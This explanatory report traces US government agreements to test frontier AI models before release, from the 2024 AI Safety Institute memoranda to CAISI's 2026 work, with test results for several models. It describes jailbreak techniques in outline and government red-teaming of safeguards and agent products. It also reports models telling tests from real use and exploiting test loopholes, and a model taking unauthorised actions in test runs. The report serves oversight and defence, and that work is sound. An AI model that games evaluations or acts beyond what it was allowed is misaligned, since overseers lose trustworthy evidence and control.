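# US government agreements to test AI models before release, from the 2024 AI Safety Institute to CAISI in 2026

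## Why the US government began testing AI models before release

Since August 2024, some American AI developers have agreed to let a small federal office test their most capable new models before public release, though no law required them to. The office is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute (the Safety Institute), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed first. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI followed in 2026.

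### Frontier models and the case for looking early

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the set of frontier models changes with every major release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses "general-purpose" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In July 2023, the White House negotiated a set of promises with AI companies and limited those about particular models to ones more powerful overall than any then on the market. It listed GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now long out of date, among the models that new ones had to surpass.

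Developers train a model on enormous amounts of data rather than programming its skills one at a time, so they find out what it can do largely by trying it. A model that writes good software may also be good at finding security holes in other people's software, and one that helps a biology student may also help someone who wants to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added protections to new models before releasing them because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

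If a problem is found only after release, many people may already be using the model, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities, risks or protections before its public release, which leaves time to repair the model or warn the people it might endanger. It also eases what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Early testing gives officials some of that data sooner, and they do not have to write a rule first.

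Developers test their own models, but there are also reasons for a government to test them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in 2023 that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework". Also, judging whether a model's advice would really help someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge that a company's staff mostly do not have. In its May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST wrote that evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and that the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

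Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability. A reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, although a worrying result is still significant.

### Testing an ability and testing a safeguard

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Because of them, "testing a model" can mean two different things.

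Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could guide someone with little training through producing a dangerous virus. If the model refuses to answer, they learn how it handles such requests but not whether it could help. To measure the most a model can do, they need a version that will answer, which is why, according to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.

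In a safeguard test, evaluators leave a model's protections in place and try to get it to help with requests it should refuse. They may reword a request, wrap it in a story or split it into parts that each look harmless. A trick that works is called a "jailbreak". Evaluators want to know how much skill and time it takes to find one, and whether it gets many kinds of harmful help or only a single answer.

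This second exercise is a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that its makers can fix them. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) explained the term as simulating attacks or misuse to develop ways of preventing them. The White House's 2023 text also used "red-teaming" for the search for dangerous abilities, so a reader can't tell from the word alone which exercise took place.

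Both results are needed to judge the risk. A model that can't provide useful information about pathogens poses little biological risk, even if its filters are weak. The risk from a model that can provide a great deal depends almost entirely on its filters and on who can remove them. Testing a version without safeguards can therefore show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but not that a member of the public could get it to do so.

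### From voluntary promises to a federal institute

The US testing agreements grew out of promises that AI companies made in 2023. On July 21, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House. According to the official fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts.

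The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The first is to red-team new models, inside and outside the company, with particular attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- hacking
- what a model can do with tools, including control of physical systems
- whether a model can copy itself
- harms to society such as bias and discrimination

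The companies also committed to publishing a report on every significant new model within the agreed scope, covering its safety evaluations, important limitations and adversarial test results. Developers usually do this in a system card, a document published at release that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI had already published one for GPT-4 that March.

The companies promised to share information about dangerous abilities, draw on independent experts and "engage closely with governments", but they did not promise to give federal staff access to unreleased models. The promises were not law. The White House called them a first step and wrote that managing the risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

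At the time of the first agreements, in August 2024, no US statute required developers to submit a model to the government before releasing it.

President Biden instead signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an instruction to the executive branch, on October 30, 2023. Its opening section lists risks to national security among the dangers of irresponsible AI use, along with fraud, bias and disinformation. The AGORA entry on the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than to private companies. The order did tell the Commerce Department to make companies that trained the very largest models report their red-teaming results, but companies could do this without giving anyone else access to their models. Any later president could also revoke the order, and President Trump did so in January 2025.

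The Commerce Department announced the Safety Institute within days of Biden's signature, at the start of November 2023. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes its job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines for AI. Elizabeth Kelly, previously an economic adviser to Biden, became its head in February 2024. That month the government also set up a consortium around the institute with more than 200 member organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft. The institute's funding was modest, at $10 million in March 2024. It had no founding statute, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could re-establish it as CAISI in June 2025, as NIST records, without waiting for Congress. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, also gives $10 million as the center's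 yearly allocation, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

Being part of NIST shaped the institute's role. NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards, work it has done for more than 120 years. It develops and publishes measurement methods and standards, which industry is generally free to adopt or ignore. One of these is its AI Risk Management Framework, which the 2023 commitments named as an example of a shared standard. NIST does not approve AI products or fine their makers.

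ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. The AI Safety Institute could try to run equivalent tests on AI models, but it had no power to set standards that models must meet. This may have helped it at the start, since a company has less to fear from showing an unfinished product to an office that cannot punish it. However, the office sees only what the company agrees to show. CAISI's page on the NIST website still refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers and to helping industry develop "voluntary standards".

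### The British model

The British government had started earlier, founding a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial budget of £100 million. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute was the first of its kind, and other governments, including the American one, set up similar ones.

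UK AISI also had difficulty relying on companies' goodwill. Politico reported in April 2024 that many AI companies had not given outsiders access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to work out common rules. That month the two governments agreed to cooperate and to run at least one joint test. When the Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, NIST said it would give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with the British.

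### What a memorandum of understanding is

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), one with each company. An MOU is a written statement of how two parties intend to work together, and it usually creates no legally enforceable duties. According to NIST, each MOU set up a framework for the Safety Institute to receive major new models before and after their release.

A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce, so if one side breaks its word, the other can sue. Federal research bodies do sign more formal agreements than the ones to test AI models. NIST's news page for the center lists a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, a federal procurement agency, and a separate "collaborative research and development agreement" with OpenMined, a non-profit. Federal law provides for the second type, which typically settles what each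 side contributes and who owns any resulting inventions.

A licence, by contrast, is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. AI developers did not need similar approval from the Safety Institute to release a model.

A regulation binds everyone in a given class, whether or not they agreed to it, and carries penalties for breaking it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

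Under an ordinary MOU, a company that stops sharing its models breaks no law, and the government has little recourse. That may not hold for every line of these memoranda, since a memorandum can still contain binding clauses, for instance on confidentiality. It is fairly safe to infer that the access provisions are unenforceable, because memoranda usually are and the government consistently uses the word "voluntary". But neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the texts, so the inference can't be checked against them.

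### Dates

The center's latest name change is the hardest event to assign a date to. Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that President Trump told all executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) dates the order to September 29, 2026, and notes that the order gives the new term the old one's existing legal definition, so both refer to the same technology. NIST's page for the center gives no date for the switch to CAISSI. The new name appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) on October 12, so the switch most likely happened in early October.

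- **August 29, 2024:** The Safety Institute announces its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **June 3, 2025:** Commerce Secretary Lutnick announces that the Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- **May 5, 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the renegotiation of the first two.
- **June 2, 2026:** President Trump signs *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which sets up a classified process for assessing frontier models' hacking abilities.
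- **Early October 2026 (probable):** CAISI becomes CAISSI.

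## What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in August 2024

OpenAI and the Safety Institute had been negotiating for at least four weeks when NIST announced the agreements on August 29. In July 2024 a group of senators sent OpenAI a list of questions about its safety practices. In question nine of the copy released by Senator Schatz's office, they asked whether the company would let US agencies test its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products are built on) before deployment. By August 2 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted on X that the company was working on an early-access agreement with the Safety Institute, as VentureBeat reported. In the same week OpenAI endorsed a Senate bill that would have established the institute in law, according to CDO Magazine's *OpenAI to Collaborate with US AI Safety Institute for Safety Testing* (2024).

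On July 31, 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, said that all the leading developers had committed to working with it on pre-release tests, according to *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She was counting the White House promises of 2023 and similar pledges made through the G7. This was a generous reading of the 2023 text, which did not promise federal access to unreleased models. Four weeks later, only two companies had signed memoranda. By then, 16 companies had made the White House promises, according to FedScoop, which judged that the new agreements "go deeper" because they let the government review the models themselves.

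### The announced terms

Each company signed its own memorandum, as Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) reported. The two are probably similar, since NIST described both in the same few sentences, but the companies could have negotiated different deadlines or kinds of access.

The institute was to receive "major new models". NIST did not define "major", and the best guide is what Kelly had said at CSIS a month earlier. A reporting rule under Biden's executive order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as most models then on sale. Kelly said the institute was looking beyond those, at models that showed a substantial increase in capabilities, and that some smaller ones, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, were improving in ways that surprised people. On that reading, whether a model counted as major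 would depend more on its new capabilities than on how much computing was used to train it.

Somebody has to decide whether a model is a big step forward before the government tests it, when only the developer has seen it. Unless the memoranda contain a rule for this, the company in effect chooses what to submit. NIST also didn't say whether it counts upgrades to existing models or models that a company uses internally and never sells.

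The agreements provided for access "prior to and following" public release but set no minimum period. In *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, Waters quotes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that instead refers to tests "before widespread deployment". Read literally, that would allow a company to give the model to some customers before it was tested.

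How long testers have a model before its release matters a great deal. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. Government testers who got a model at the start of such a week could run tests they had already prepared, but they would have little time to investigate unexpected results. NIST did not say that a company would delay a release until the testers had finished. Access after release partly makes up for this, because testers can continue their work and check whether later changes have made the model more dangerous, but the public can already use the model by then.

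NIST also said little about what "access" consists of. A company can let testers send questions to a model through an API, a software interface, while the model stays on the company's own computers. It can also hand over the weights, which lets testers examine the model's inner workings or retrain it, but a second copy increases the risk of theft. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the Safety Institute, said in the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025) that some red-teaming is done through an API and reveals nothing about a model that an ordinary user could not see. Haven (2024) suggested in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that a shared, secure API might be the cheapest solution, since more and more governments wanted access. Neither was describing the terms of the memoranda. NIST's announcement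 did not mention weights, or versions of a model with the safeguards removed.

The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. Kelly had told CSIS that the institute combined testing, research and guidance, an unusual mix for a government body, because so much was still unknown, including why models produce some of their outputs and which safeguards work best. NIST described the risks only as "a range of risk areas". Knight later listed the early priorities as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to develop other AI models in harmful ways.

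Working with the developers is useful because they know their models better than anyone, but it also means the companies under test help design the tests. NIST did not say who would own the research, or whether a company could stop the institute from publishing it.

Feedback on safety improvements is the vaguest item. NIST wrote that the institute "plans to provide" it, together with UK AISI, which describes an intention and may not be a term of the memoranda. The British role had a precedent. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic had given UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with the US institute under a memorandum between the two governments. NIST did not say whether other federal agencies, Congress or the public would see the US institute's results, or whether a company had to fix a problem, or even reply, before it released the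 model.

### Legal form and secrecy

On the day of the announcement, a NIST spokesperson told a reporter that the agency would not share the memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Neither memorandum appears to have become public since. No records request or leak is known to have produced one, though a court filing could contain a copy that has gone unnoticed.

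Attempts to obtain other AI agreements have had mixed results. A records lawsuit led to the release of four Pentagon agreements with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Intercept (2026) found that all four include an "information sharing" provision under which the companies would give the military access to their best language models and advise it on AI strategy. These are contracts for military prototypes, separate from the testing memoranda, but their release shows that a company's commercial interests don't always keep an entire AI agreement secret. In autumn 2026, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) refused to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents about a newer voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information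 on AI Testing Framework*.

Jackson (2024) called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements" in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST did not use those words in its announcement.

If OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a firmer agreement, it was most likely a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the type that CAISI later signed with OpenMined. Federal law allows an agency to keep commercially valuable results of a CRADA confidential for up to five years, even when its own staff produced them, so a company might well want one. NIST mentioned no CRADA in August 2024. It did announce the OpenMined one, in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, which makes it a little less likely that it had signed one for the testing without mentioning it.

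OpenAI and Anthropic had both joined the institute's research consortium in February 2024, as SC Magazine noted. NIST's published call for members required them to sign a CRADA, so each company probably had one with NIST. But the consortium worked on shared guidelines, and nothing suggests that its CRADAs governed access to unreleased models. In May 2026 a spokesperson was still calling the two arrangements "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

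Knight said in the podcast by Frazier and colleagues that pre-deployment testing usually has "NDAs [non-disclosure agreements] and MOUs in place" to keep trade secrets confidential. Knight, a former insider, was describing the usual practice rather than these two deals, but the account makes it likely that each memorandum either contained a confidentiality clause or came with a separate agreement. Even without such terms, federal law gave the companies some protection. Federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information. These rules also make it hard for outsiders to learn what a test found.

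### Why each side signed

Kelly argued at CSIS that safety helps the industry grow, because people who trust AI will adopt it and adoption drives innovation. The host, Gregory Allen, asked why the government needed to be involved if companies already had a commercial reason to make safe products. Kelly replied that the stakes were very high and that protecting national security was a core government function. Kelly added that the institute could draw on expertise that companies lacked, from the intelligence agencies on hacking and from the health and energy departments on biological risks. Kelly also said that laboratories were developing different standards and somebody had to establish which were best.

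Kelly also said it was an advantage that the institute was "not a regulatory organization", because it could move quickly in a constantly changing field. Kelly believed companies were eager to cooperate because a serious accident could be one of the biggest obstacles to innovation.

Clark wrote on X that Anthropic was looking forward to a pre-deployment test of its next model and called third-party testing a really important part of the AI ecosystem. In April, Clark had told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Anthropic may have learned from the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took place between the two remarks, that the difficulties were manageable. The company had already shown interest in a capable government tester in 2023, when it publicly called for an extra $15 million for NIST's work on AI, SC Magazine reported.

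Altman said OpenAI was happy to have reached an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models", and that for many reasons it was important for this to happen at the national level. "US needs to continue to lead!" he added. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also spoke of American leadership and hoped the work would offer a framework for the rest of the world.

The remark about the national level had a particular meaning that week because California's legislature was about to pass its own bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who failed to comply. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024), published the day the federal agreements were announced, mentioned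 the bill. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that the legislature, by passing it in late August, did something Congress had not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after it passed.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, which had pushed for amendments, said that its benefits likely outweighed its risks, according to GZERO Media (2024). The California bill probably made the federal agreements more attractive to OpenAI, since a voluntary arrangement was more comfortable than a state law enforced through lawsuits. Altman's wording and the company's support for the Senate bill fit this explanation. But there is no direct evidence that the California bill was the deciding factor for OpenAI, and the senators had also asked the company in July for the kind of access it agreed to give. The bill does not explain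 why Anthropic signed, since Anthropic did so the same week while leaning towards supporting the bill.

### The criticism of voluntary terms

Stephanie Haven, a technology policy fellow at Berkeley who had worked on safety at Meta, published one of the more detailed critiques that September. Haven called accountability the "missing link". The full agreement was not public, and NIST had not said which findings would warrant action or what would happen if a company ignored one. Haven also doubted that the institute could easily hire the people it needed, because leading private-sector researchers could earn close to $1 million a year.

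Britain's experience gave some reason to worry about voluntary access. In 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers pledged to let UK AISI test their models. By June 2024, Haven wrote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, but OpenAI had shared models after launch, and it was unclear whether it had ever shared one before launch.

A company can also keep a vague promise in a way that achieves little. One of the White House commitments was to reward outsiders for finding flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran reward programmes that technically qualified but excluded jailbreaks and other ways of getting a model to help with misuse, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher quoted in Transformer. The testing memoranda may have the same weakness. If they set no minimum standard, a few days with a heavily restricted API would count as access to a major new model before release.

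Defenders of voluntary testing had reasonable arguments against making it compulsory. Knight argued in 2025 that evaluations were still too unreliable for the government to require a particular score on a particular test, and that a universal pass mark would hold back innovation without necessarily making anyone safer. Haven also thought the agreements were worthwhile because they would prepare the government in case testing later became routine.

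Knight's argument is a reason not to set a pass mark, but much of what was missing in August 2024 did not require one. However immature the science was, the institute could have published the memoranda with trade secrets blacked out, set a minimum testing period and asked companies to answer serious findings in writing. Its draft guidance, released that July, had urged developers to tell the public more about their testing.

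## How a test is run and what the tests have found

The Safety Institute and UK AISI published full technical reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they tested under the first agreements. Both models are long out of date, but the reports still appear to be the most detailed public record of how the US government tests an unreleased American model.

### OpenAI's o1, from handover to release

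OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024. It was one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Before the release, OpenAI gave the US and UK AI Safety Institutes access to a version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. The institutes describe a "limited period of access" in their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) but give no dates. They also say they used an API with every model they tested, so OpenAI probably kept the weights on its own computers.

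In many of the tests, o1 worked as an agent, meaning it could act on a computer instead of only answering questions. The testers' software sent o1 a task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. o1 replied with a command, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the result to the record, and the process repeated until o1 finished or ran out of turns.

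Before running the full set of tests, staff tried their set-up on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in it that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They found many, because this early o1 often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. They rewrote prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and ran the full set. Some problems remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Without this work, a low score might only mean that the testers had not yet learned to use the model, while real users would have months to learn.

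The institutes ran separate tests for hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They compared o1 with four models already on the market: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the older and newer versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1 was no better than these, releasing it would add little to what an attacker could already get.

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | Safety Institute | 45% | 35% |
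| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (9 tasks) | Safety Institute | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

The 40 public challenges came from competitions in which teams break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and the Safety Institute counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked. This is reasonable for hacking because a real attacker can also keep trying and will usually know when an attempt has succeeded. The best earlier model solved 14 challenges and o1 solved 18. Each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so that gap alone is weak evidence of progress. The results on individual challenges are more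 convincing, because o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. None of the five models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them written privately so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. At the "apprentice" level, which means one to three years of professional experience, o1 scored 36% according to the joint report's detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, but one summary in the joint report gives 46%. Only two challenges needed an expert, and none needed the skills of a government hacking team.

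The Safety Institute tested o1 on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection about practical laboratory research. o1 did worse than PhD-level experts in four of the five categories and about as well as the experts in the fifth, reading tables. Access to ordinary bioinformatics software improved its answers about DNA and protein sequences. On 33 questions about cloning, it matched the experts when the testers asked each question 20 times and took its most common answer. Scores generally fell when the testers rewrote some of the sequence questions without answer choices, so the choices had probably given the models some help. UK AISI did not publish its own results on biology.

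According to NIST, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Overall, NIST found that o1 performed largely on a par with the earlier models, except in cryptography.

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. There is no public record of what OpenAI did with them, and these results gave it little reason to hold the model back. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated the day of the release, mentions the two institutes' tests but not their results. NIST published the results on December 18, 13 days after the release.

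The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested an early version briefly, in a few areas, and had spent far less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost. UK AISI added that it could not say how capable o1 might be at its best. All these limits make it more likely that the tests understated o1's abilities than overstated them.

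### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their results on November 19. They had not shared results of this kind before, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The scores were again close to those of earlier models. In NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the model solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. It solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges, compared with 29% for the best earlier model.

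The institutes also tested Sonnet's safeguards, which the o1 report did not cover. The Safety Institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which worked most of the time. UK AISI, which also used its own jailbreaks, could routinely get past the protections. NIST said this was consistent with earlier research on other models and noted that a developer may have defences beyond those built into the model. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, as they later did with OpenAI, but did not report whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

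The two reports suggest that a single score is only a rough measure. When the upgraded Sonnet served as a comparison model in the o1 tests a month later, it scored 46% on the apprentice-level hacking challenges, up from 36%. On the machine-learning tasks it had scored 57% in November, but in December no comparison model scored above 49%. The testers may have changed their set-up in between. There were also only 13 apprentice-level challenges, so solving one more adds almost eight points, and a ten-point lead of one model over another on such a test means very little.

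In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they planned longer tests after release, "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". The institutes do not appear to have published a follow-up on Sonnet.

### Flaws found and repaired in 2025

By the summer of 2025, the testers were attacking finished products and their protections as well as scoring models, and the companies were fixing the flaws the testers found.

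ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, can use a web browser and run commands on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access, learned how the system was built and then attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

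According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought that the company's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, though CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes that view to OpenAI's engineers. After further work, CAISI built a combined attack that succeeded about half the time. By then, customers already had the product. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

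UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse since May. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests. Its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user for them.

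Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions of the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some and improved its detection of others. One jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address it. The company does not say which institute found what, so readers cannot tell how much of this work CAISI did.

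Both companies published their accounts on September 12. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies are therefore the main source on their own flaws, and they have more reason to write about those they fixed than about any they chose not to fix. Still, the posts show that companies changed products because of what government testers found, which the 2024 reports had left unclear.

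OpenAI also wrote that ongoing work of this kind can go deeper and be more valuable than a single test before a launch. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, and it was in daily contact with the testers at critical times.

### Testing models with reduced safeguards

Refusals can badly distort a measurement. OpenAI has a set of 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from early 2026, declined to answer some of them fully. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model scored 65% if those answers counted as wrong and 83.8% if they counted as right. OpenAI's benchmark for expert performance on these questions is 80%, so the model appears to be above or below it depending on how those answers are counted.

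Model versions that don't refuse requests are also useful for testing safeguards. Anthropic gave the institutes a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then see which layers of protection stopped it. They could also use the unprotected version to judge how harmful an answer was, since a jailbreak may get an answer out of a model but lower the answer's quality.

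OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its GPT-5.6 family, shows how much a model can differ from a product with safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83% of a set of hacking tasks using the best jailbreak OpenAI found, almost exactly the same share as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded 10% of the time, and after fixes it never succeeded. That last result applies only to one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about.

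Testers may also have help that no attacker would have. OpenAI gave UK AISI details of its safeguards, let it read the reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for an outsider to reach.

The same caution applies to tests of how a model behaves. UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off Anthropic's hacking safeguards, and said the set-up did not reflect commercial use.

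Results from an unprotected model are still relevant to the public because they show what someone could do after stealing the weights or breaking through every filter. Some customers also get fewer restrictions by design. As Ticong explains, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. A test with reduced safeguards is therefore more informative about Mythos than about Fable.

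A low score from a model tested without safeguards is only partly reassuring. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes all such results as a lower bound, because better prompts, extra training or longer runs might bring out abilities the testers missed.

### What the system cards of 2026 contain

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes CAISI's tests of the model. CAISI received one version close to the model OpenAI was about to launch and another that refused less often. Working with other parts of the government, it tested whether these versions could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios related to national security. It found no broad increase in such abilities over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. In hacking, GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on two kinds of test, but experts who tested it manually saw only a marginal improvement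 over GPT-5.3-Codex. They used the near-launch version and switched to the other when it refused.

The card gives many scores from UK AISI but none from CAISI. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved about 90% of expert-level hacking tasks when allowed five attempts, and it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

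The GPT-5.6 card followed on July 9. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that this card and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The GPT-5.6 card's table of contents is consistent with this. It has four sections on UK AISI's work, covering hacking, alignment, how easily people can monitor the model, and safeguards, but none on CAISI's, which had two in April. However, much of UK AISI's work measured the model rather than identifying vulnerabilities in its protections. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the 32-step attack in seven out of ten attempts. Transformer is the only source here for the claim about Anthropic's card.

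CAISI may have tested GPT-5.6 despite the missing section. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, and OpenAI has left out the results of a completed test before, in the o1 card. A division of labour may also explain part of the pattern. For GPT-5.5, CAISI tested what the model could do, while UK AISI tested both that and the model's safeguards. If that division continued, UK AISI would have found most of the flaws in the safeguards. CAISI found such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, and may find more for that reason.

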